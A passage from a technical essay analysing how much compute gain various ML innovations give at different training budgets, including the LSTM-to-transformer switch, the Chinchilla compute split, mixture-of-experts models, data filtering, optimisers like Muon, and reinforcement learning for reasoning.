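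When Ho and colleagues let algorithmic progress change only the exponents, their model predicted held-out results about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress. But the exponents in that model change gradually with the calendar year, which is a poor description of a single switch from one architecture to another.

None of these studies compares the compute exponents of pure LSTMs and transformers, so the direct evidence comes from the text and speech experiments. The text experiment also has weaknesses.

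### Tiny models and a long extrapolation

The largest transformer run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6ND, and the largest LSTM run took about 10^17. The fits start at 10^16, so each line is fitted to data spanning little more than one factor of ten in compute. Estimating a gain at 10^22 FLOP means extending the lines by about five more factors of ten.

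The stated margins of error are at most 0.001 on each exponent, but they reflect only the scatter of points around the line. In a tougher test, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% narrower or wider while keeping the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured. Their estimate of all algorithmic progress up to 2023, most of which comes from this switch, fell by a factor of seven or rose by a factor of eleven. Applying the same test to the LSTM line alone changes the 340-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP to between 130-fold and 890-fold. The gain still grows with compute throughout that range, but its size in large runs is very uncertain.

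The choice of 1.9 for the irreducible loss matters less. Refitting with values from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the exponents only a little, and separate fits for each family all gave a value close to 1.9.

A more serious problem is that embedding parameters make up much of these tiny models. The tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At 32 numbers per token, the embedding table has 1.6 million entries, which is nearly all the parameters in the smallest models. The table accounts for 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters in the largest LSTM, and 12.9 million of the 29 million in the largest transformer. Predicting a token uses every entry in the table, so the table also accounts for most of the LSTM's compute.

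The LSTM's exponent therefore mostly describes the effect of enlarging this table. The recurrent part of the network grows with the square of the width and would overtake the table at a width of about 6,300, 16 times the largest in the experiment. The slope could change in either direction before that point. Kaplan and colleagues found that leaving such tables out of the parameter count gave much cleaner scaling laws for transformers. Repeating the LSTM experiment with a smaller vocabulary would be a useful check and would take little compute.

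Outside evidence supports the transformer's line better than the LSTM's. A separate study with the same tokenizer found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, close to the 0.093 here. Hoffmann and colleagues found a much higher exponent, 0.154, but used a different tokenizer and different data. The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 has no comparable check in text.

### How much better the LSTM could have been

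The LSTM may also have been undertuned. Changing the dropout setting lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9, which cut the removable part from 4.6 to 4.0. On the LSTM's scaling law, the same reduction would otherwise take about eight times the compute. This one setting therefore mattered as much as the gap between the two designs at 10^16 FLOP.

If poor settings hurt LSTMs of every size equally, they would inflate the gain without affecting how fast it grows. To produce the difference in slope, they would have to hurt larger LSTMs more. This is possible because the researchers took most settings from a recipe for LSTMs with about 10 million parameters and tuned only the learning rate across sizes.

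Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, the unequal exponents widen the ratio of the removable losses by only 6%, so a small reduction in the LSTM's loss could cancel the difference. If better settings lowered that loss by 0.17 at 10^17 FLOP and left it unchanged at 10^16, the two lines would be parallel over that range. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that untested "golden" settings might narrow the gap.

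They did test a two-layer LSTM, but it did worse at every size and had an even smaller exponent. Droppo and Elibol's rule of one layer for every 256 units also supports a very shallow LSTM at the widths in the experiment. But the same rule gives eight layers at 2,048 units, so nobody with 10^22 FLOP available would have built the one-layer network that the extrapolation assumes.

They would more likely have built something like Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs, which had several layers, normalisation (rescaling that keeps training stable) and shortcut connections between layers, all standard features of transformers too. In speech, the transformer's advantage over these stronger LSTMs still grew with compute, though the power was only about half of what Gundlach and colleagues found in text. This result is the best available reply to the objection that the text experiment used too plain an LSTM,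 although the different task may account for some of the difference in power.

Translation researchers improved their recurrent networks soon after the transformer appeared. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) describes RNMT+, a recurrent system that outscored an older recurrent system and a convolutional one by about 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A large transformer beat those two systems by about the same margin. RNMT+ had about as many parameters as that transformer and used fewer FLOP per sentence. Total training compute also depends on how many sentences each system needs to train on, so this isn't a full comparison at equal compute. Still, it suggests that some of the transformer's lead over the systems of 2017 came from how dated those systems were.

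*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a much newer redesign of the LSTM, at far larger scales. The compute an xLSTM needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the compute for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length. The models had from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Even training the smallest model on the fewest tokens takes about 10^18 FLOP, more than any run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment. The xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM, so a replication by a group with less of a stake would be valuable.

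If the result holds up, the widening gap comes from the LSTM as developers built it before 2018, and other recurrent networks may not show it. The historical gain would still be real, because developers in 2017 had no xLSTM to choose. But the measured growth of that gain with compute would depend heavily on using the old LSTM as the reference algorithm, and the transformer would show no gain over an xLSTM.

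## The Chinchilla correction and the budgets at which it pays

After choosing an architecture, a developer has to decide how big the model should be. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. With 10^21 FLOP, for example, a developer can train 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens or 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. A model that is too small can't learn everything in its training text, while one that is too large gets too little text to make use of its size.

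### Two rules for splitting a budget

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Under their rule, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* replaced this advice in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, which gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

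DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, so the split between parameters and text wasn't the only difference.

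### Why the first rule was off

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its errors one at a time. Copying the original method gave a model-size exponent of 0.84 on one dataset. The original study had found 0.88, or 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed between parameter updates.

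The first error was leaving out the compute used by the network's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This understated compute by roughly 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Correcting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.

The next factor was the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models had to train past it before they performed well, so they appeared to need more data than they did. This made the need for data seem to grow slowly with compute. A shorter warm-up for smaller models reduced the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one optimiser setting for each model size brought it to 0.50, in line with the 2022 rule.

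Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how the 2020 study counted parameters. They simulated training runs from the Chinchilla loss formula, excluding embedding parameters from the count and keeping to the model sizes in the 2020 study. The simulation gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5. They also trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when excluding embeddings.

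In both explanations, the error comes from very small models, where embeddings, the last layer and the warm-up matter most. The 2020 rule therefore fitted small runs reasonably well but was inaccurate when developers extended it to large ones.

Porian and colleagues also found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings cut the loss substantially in their smaller runs but only slightly in their larger ones, which used up to about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. By contrast, the gain from changing the split between model size and training data grows with compute.

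### Calculating the gain at each budget

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from changing the split without training any new models. They assumed that the Chinchilla loss formula is true, with its published constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a given budget C, the number of tokens is C/(6N), and the best N is the one that minimises L. If R is the removable loss, L − 1.69, then a developer who always chooses the best split needs this much compute to reach it:

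C_best = 5.4 × 10^19 / R^6.51

The 2020 rule, converted to FLOP, gives

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

Putting these values into the loss formula gives the removable loss that a follower of the 2020 rule would reach. The gain, M(C), is C divided by the compute that the best split needs for the same loss:

M(C) = C · (406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28)^6.51 / (5.4 × 10^19)

At 10^23 FLOP, for example, the 2020 rule gives 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The size term is 0.056 and the data term is 0.371, for a removable loss of 0.427. The best split reaches that loss with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the gain is 7.3. This table repeats the calculation at other budgets.

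| Training compute | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens under the 2020 rule | Tokens per parameter | Gain, M(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 23 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 8 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.3 | 7.3 |
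| 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 0.04 | 46 |

The correction saved little money for anyone training near 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP. A 10^20 FLOP run costs $190, and the better split between model size and training data would save about $35 of that. At that budget, the 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues recommends a model 2.2 times the best size, but they estimated that training a model that much too large takes only 20% more compute.

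The gain grows because the 2020 rule gives large models too little data. Under that rule, the data term falls only as C^(−0.076), about half as fast as the removable loss falls with the best split, so it comes to dominate the loss. Gundlach and colleagues also give a shortcut for large budgets that ignores the size term. But at 10^23 FLOP that term is still 13% of the removable loss, and raising the loss to the power 6.51 magnifies the error from leaving it out. The shortcut therefore gives a gain of 3.0 instead of 7.3.

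The two splits coincide at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Below that point, the 2020 rule gives models that are too small, and the calculated gain rises again, to 1.5 at 10^17 FLOP. Part of this rise occurs because the 2020 rule leaves out embedding parameters, while the loss formula includes them. Pearce and Song estimate that including embeddings would roughly double the size of the model the rule gives at 10^17 FLOP.

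All these gains are stated at the old method's compute. As with the transformer, the gain is larger for a developer with a fixed budget. With the best split, a run of 10^20 FLOP matches one of about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP under the 2020 rule, and a run of 10^23 FLOP matches one of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The correction could therefore have been very valuable at the top of the range of small training budgets, if the formula holds there and the developer would otherwise have followed the 2020 rule.

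### How far the constants can be trusted

The published constants are flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of about 240 of the original runs from a graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead researchers confirmed. The original paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

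The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's budget should have about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The refitted constants imply about 20:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The 2020 rule can also be read in more than one way. It applies to training with very small batches, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training at a more practical batch size takes twice the compute. One reading is therefore that a developer should halve the budget before applying the rule, which makes the recommended model about 40% smaller.

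Hoffmann and colleagues appear to have read the rule this way. In a direct test at 10^21 FLOP, they took its recommendation to be 4.68 billion parameters, which is exactly what halving the budget gives. Gundlach and colleagues' conversion gives 7.7 billion. In the test, a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat a 4.74-billion-parameter one, but the gain over a 4.68-billion-parameter model is only 1.3 under the published formula, not the 1.8 in the table.

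The next table shows how M(C) changes with these choices.

| Assumptions | 10^19 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 46 |
| Published constants before rounding | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 33 |
| Refitted constants | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 17 |
| Refitted constants, 2020 rule at half the budget | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 7.6 |

The gain is close to 1 at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP and grows with compute in every row, but its size at large budgets is uncertain by a factor of about six. With a fixed budget of 10^23 FLOP, replacing only the constants with their refitted values lowers the estimated gain from 26-fold to about sevenfold.

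At large budgets, the calculation also uses the formula where it fits badly. Above about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, models that follow the 2020 rule get fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Five runs in the reconstructed data had ratios this low, and some of them had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain these results and left them out of their main fit. If such high losses are typical of models trained on so little data per parameter, the table understates the gain at large budgets.

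A different formula could also change the large-budget figures. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one in which the effects of model size and data interact. When fitted to a full grid of runs, it predicted distant runs only slightly better than the Chinchilla formula did. When both were fitted to a much more limited set of runs, its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's.

The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter is better supported than the constants. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the reported model sizes differed by up to 15.2% from sizes calculated from the models' dimensions, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used.

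### What developers did in practice

M(C) measures the gain over a developer who followed the 2020 rule exactly, and few developers are known to have done so. Porian and colleagues write that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear which recipe the developers used. Developers trained most of the largest models before Chinchilla on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

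GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the 2020 rule, it would have had about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. With the published constants, the best split would have needed 11 times less compute than the 2020 rule but only 3 times less than GPT-3's split. With the refitted constants, the gain over GPT-3's split falls to a factor of 1.6. For Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, the gain over the split used is a factor of 6.3 with the published constants and 2.9 with the refitted ones. The real savings were therefore smaller than M(C) suggests, even for some of the largest models of the time.

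Researchers with small budgets often made the opposite mistake of training small models for too long. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers typically trained models until they had almost stopped improving. They estimated that a larger model, stopped earlier, could reach the same loss with 65% less compute. The exact number is doubtful because it comes from the same experiments as their flawed rule. But if it is roughly right, a small developer gained more by switching from the usual practice to the 2020 rule than by later switching from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule.

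Many developers now depart from the 2022 rule on purpose. Running a model takes compute in proportion to its size, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this as optimising for the inference budget, the compute used to run the finished model.

Under the refitted formula, training with 10^23 FLOP and 200 tokens per parameter produces a model with 9 billion parameters. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens would reach the same loss with 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but the model would have 23 billion parameters. So the developer uses 1.6 times as much training compute to reduce the compute for each use by about 60%. At 10^20 FLOP, the same ratio multiplies training compute by 1.5, so the proportion of extra training compute, unlike the gain from the correction, hardly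 depends on scale.

### Why the gain can't be repeated

The Chinchilla correction could save at most the compute wasted by the earlier, mistaken split between model size and training data. Once a developer uses the best split, changing it brings no further gain (a factor of 1) at any budget.

Smaller adjustments are still possible. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best ratio depends on data quality, with better text needing fewer tokens per parameter. But the loss changes little near the best ratio. In the refitted formula, a developer with 10^23 FLOP who uses twice the best number of tokens per parameter wastes only about 5% of the compute. Another severalfold gain would require the current rule to be wrong by far more than a factor of two, which is unlikely because studies have repeatedly found a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

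Continuing to compare against the 2020 rule would hide this limit. With the refitted constants, M(C) rises from 17 at 10^25 FLOP to 39 at 10^26, so the measured gain would more than double as training runs grew, even if methods had not improved since 2022.

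## Other innovations: gains that grow, stay constant or shrink with compute

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction help large runs more than small ones, but not all other innovations do. Small refinements to the transformer bring almost the same gain at every budget. The gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, while the gain from filtering web text shrinks. Researchers disagree about newer optimisers, and nobody has measured a gain function for reinforcement learning.

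### Refinements to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues measured several refinements with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model at a time. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all variants could reach.

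| Newer component | What it does | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Lets one signal inside a layer control how much of another passes through | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | Marks each token's position by rotating the numbers that attention compares | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales the signal before each layer, which steadies training | Post-normalisation | 1.87 |
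| RMSNorm | Rescales with a simpler formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |
| AdamW | Sets the step size separately for each parameter | SGD (one step size for all) | 1.67 |

These figures are rough. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from rotary encoding at 1.7, while an earlier test found 1.1 to 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to depend on text length, and their sequences had only 128 tokens. The gain from AdamW depends on batch size, which was 64 in their test. With batches above 128, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD. Large runs need big batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so AdamW may help large developers more than the table shows.

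The exponents from Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments, given earlier as 0.089 for transformers with 2017 components and 0.093 for modern transformers, imply that the combined gain grows by a factor of 1.1 for each tenfold increase in compute. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grows by a factor of 1.9. At that rate of 1.1, the combined gain, measured at 1.33 at about 10^15 FLOP, would reach about 2.9 at 10^23.

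So the refinements are only approximately scale-independent. The gap between the exponents is bigger than the statistical error in the fits, but imperfect tuning could easily produce a gap that small. Gundlach and colleagues also tested the old components only as a group, so a growing gain from one could offset a shrinking gain from another. In a separate scaling test, they found nearly the same slope for SGD as for AdamW, though the SGD runs were unstable.

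### Why the gains don't multiply

If the refinements worked independently, their gains would multiply, and the ablations would imply a combined gain of 3.55 times for everything in the table except AdamW. But the 2017 family needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern family to reach a loss of 5.3.

Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T, because the rest of it was designed for a different engine. Similarly, two model components may work well only together. Suppose a model with both needs 50 units of compute, while a model with one or neither needs 100. Removing either component doubles the compute, so the two ablations each show a gain of 2, and multiplying them gives 4, although the true combined gain is 2. A developer who adds one modern component to an old design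 may therefore gain less than the ablation implies.

The size of the shortfall depends on how the models are compared. The figure of 1.33 comes from scaling laws fitted to whole families of models. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, they found a combined gain of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

They report a second shortfall for the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, where the predicted gain is 21.7 but the measured gain is 7.9, or 5.9 from individual curves. This is hardly independent evidence, because the prediction includes the same refinements. Without them, the predicted gain from the LSTM to the 2017 transformer is 6.1 (21.7 divided by 3.55) and the measured gain is 5.9 (7.9 divided by 1.33), so nearly all of the second shortfall comes from the first.

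### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. They didn't train any such models, and based the figure on earlier comparisons that mostly found a twofold gain or less. Forethought argues that the gain is larger and grows with compute, citing two studies that measured it at several budgets.

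Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They tested designs mainly at 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, after working out how the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and text change with compute for each type of model. The gain was larger when a smaller share of the experts was active, and it grew with compute. With experts of about the best size, their fitted formula simplifies to

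gain = (a + 0.016)^(−s), where s = 0.076·log₁₀(C) − 1.025

Here, a is the share of experts active for each token and C is training compute. Tian and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithms, but base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size reproduce their prediction of a gain above 7 at 10^22 FLOP. The next table applies the full formula to that design and to one with fewer, larger experts.

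| Training compute | Larger experts, 7.8% active | Smaller experts, 3.1% active |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4.3 | 9.1 |

The older estimate of 2 is therefore about right for the coarser design in small runs. Even in a $190 run of 10^20 FLOP, the finer design could save a developer most of the compute. The budgets in the last two rows are beyond those used to fit the formula.

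Tian and colleagues checked the prediction for 10^22 FLOP with one pair of models. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters and used 0.85 billion of them per token, while the dense model had 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, which took seven times as much compute for the dense model. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model.

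By the study's own rules, a trillion tokens was about three times the best amount for the dense model and four times for the mixture, so the comparison was fairly even. The dense model learned faster early in training, and the mixture caught up later. One likely reason is that each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it, so it trains on very little text in a short run.

### Why a fixed amount of text misleads

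In an influential 2022 study, Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about scale, predicting that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models above about a trillion parameters. But they trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of its size. For a trillion-parameter model, that would be 0.13 tokens per parameter, far below the usual rule of thumb of 20 for dense models.

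Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that this design penalises mixtures, which need longer training before they beat dense models. Under Tian and colleagues' rules, the best mixture at 10^20 FLOP trains on about 34 billion tokens and the best dense model on 22 billion, while the mixture uses about a third less compute per token. Giving both models the same size and amount of text therefore leaves the mixture undertrained and understates its gain.

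Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of training text across more than 100 runs, training models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They fitted separate scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models and dense transformers, then chose the best model size and amount of text for each compute budget. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and they projected that this ratio would exceed 40 above 10^25 FLOP.

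At 10^20 FLOP, this is more than four times the gain in Tian and colleagues' formula. They attribute the gap partly to a sparser design, which activates one expert in 64 instead of one in 32, and partly to Krajewski and colleagues' use of the same training settings at every scale. The second explanation favors the lower estimate, since settings that suit one type of model can handicap the other.

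The projected gain of 40 at 10^25 FLOP also depends on small details of the fit. The rounded coefficients that Krajewski and colleagues publish give a gain of about 19 at 2 × 10^20 FLOP but only about 26 at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, though far more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the mixture's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26 in Tian and colleagues' formula and by 1.15 in Krajewski and colleagues' projection. The corresponding figure for the transformer was 2.4.

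A mixture also needs enough memory to hold all its experts, including the ones it isn't using, and FLOP don't measure this requirement. Tian and colleagues' mixture has nearly three times as many parameters to store as the dense model it matched, which matters to a small developer with only a few chips.

### Filtering web text

Common Crawl, the usual source of web text for training, contains a lot of spam, repetition and broken pages. Developers filter it heavily to raise the average quality of the text, and one popular dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only about 1% to 2% of the original.

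In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how this trade-off changes with compute. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and the filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as many times as was useful, and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

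The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute. A large model trained for long enough learns all it can from a small filtered dataset, but can still improve by training on the unfiltered text. Even after 100 billion tokens, the 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of doing better when trained on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did.

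Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can tolerate by adding documents with shuffled words to the training data. These documents made the smallest model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with moderate amounts of them than with none, presumably because a model can still learn from them which words occur together. Larger models seem able to learn from poor text without losing what they have learned from good text.

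The gain from filtering starts above 1, falls to 1 where the curves cross, and then drops below 1, which makes filtering a handicap. The gain is undefined for any loss lower than the best that the filtered text allows.

The crossing point depends on how much raw text is available. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the raw text. This happened after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, these runs take about 4 × 10^18, 4 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Making the sample 15 times as large thus raised the crossing point by a factor of 150.

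Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens and found a crossing near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest current pretraining runs. The extrapolation is long, but even a large error would leave small training budgets far below the crossing, so someone with 10^20 FLOP and access to the whole web would do better to filter it.

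A small developer who has only a little text, such as the web pages in a rare language, may do better to filter it lightly or not at all. In the experiment, unfiltered text worked best for the smallest sample, in a run that would cost about $8. However, Mohri and colleagues tested only samples of Common Crawl and measured the results mainly on English text.

They don't convert the benefit of filtering into a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better datasets give a gain of up to threefold, based on other researchers' runs at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, but consider that figure highly uncertain.

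### Newer optimisers

AdamW adjusts each parameter based on that parameter's history. Muon, the best known of the newer optimisers, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few directions in the matrix don't dominate. Its inventors and others reported that it needed about half as much compute as AdamW.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain that shrank with model size. They compared eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. They tuned each optimiser separately, first exhaustively on small models and then by extrapolating the best settings to larger ones. No optimiser's gain over AdamW exceeded about 1.4-fold, and the gain fell to 1.1-fold in the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A scaling law fitted to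 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

The gain from Muon and similar optimisers shrank as models got larger, but at a fixed model size it grew with the amount of training text, so it wouldn't necessarily shrink in every larger run. Wen and colleagues measured the gain in training tokens, which leaves out the extra computation in each of Muon's steps. They put that overhead below 10% in a good implementation, but a 10% overhead would cancel a 1.1-fold gain.

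In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the decline to poor settings in the larger models. They derived rules for how the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) should change as a model gets wider and deeper. Muon and two similar optimisers kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but the gain quickly vanished as models grew when the rules were wrong.

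A slightly wrong learning rate could explain the disagreement, because the difference between a gain of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is only about 1.2% of the loss. This estimate uses Qiu and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 for the whole loss.

Later results mostly support a gain that stays constant with compute. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) fits scaling laws to AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, and finds nearly identical exponents of about 0.05. To reach the loss chosen for the comparison, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and the modified version needed 2.01 times less.

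*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) bears more directly on the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters. On 1.2-billion-parameter models, it again finds a gain of about 1.1 for ordinary Muon, but 1.2 to 1.3 for a version that controls the size of the weights. In a test with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter as in the prediction, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. This difference is imprecise because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. The test also doesn't show how ordinary Muon would have performed.

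Results from image generation are similar. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon kept its advantage over AdamW from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters when compared by training step. However, AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time at every size, because Muon's steps took longer.

Whether the choice of optimiser can change the scaling exponent is less settled. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that if it can, forecasts based on AdamW would underestimate the returns to compute with Muon. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) finds that, in a model with about 100 million parameters, loss falls faster with Muon than with SGD as the amount of training text grows. This doesn't show that Muon's gain over AdamW grows with compute, because the comparison is with SGD, which few developers of language models use, and the model size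 was fixed.

A well-tuned new optimiser probably brings a roughly constant gain of between 1.1 and 2 times, which is easier to lose in a large run because large models take too much compute to tune thoroughly. A small developer can test settings with little compute and has a good chance of getting the full benefit. Tuning the old optimiser may help just as much. Wen and colleagues doubled the speed of a widely copied AdamW recipe for a 100-million-parameter model by changing only its learning rate.

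### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

The innovations described so far improve pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models also cost much more to run.

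There are good reasons to expect this gain to depend on scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. If it solves a problem on 10% of attempts, it has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.16%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Forethought adds that small models level off at much lower performance than larger ones with more pretraining, but calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

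The largest public study of the question is by Khatri and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost over $1 million at the H100 rental prices given earlier. According to the updated version of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, Khatri and colleagues describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

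r(C) = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r is the average reward, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, r₀ is the starting reward and r_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half the possible improvement is reached, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

Model size had the largest effect of the factors they varied. A 17B×16 mixture-of-experts model surpassed a dense model with 8 billion parameters using one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This sixfold saving isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because it leaves out the compute used to pretrain the two models. It also compares two models trained with the same method, while a gain function compares two methods.

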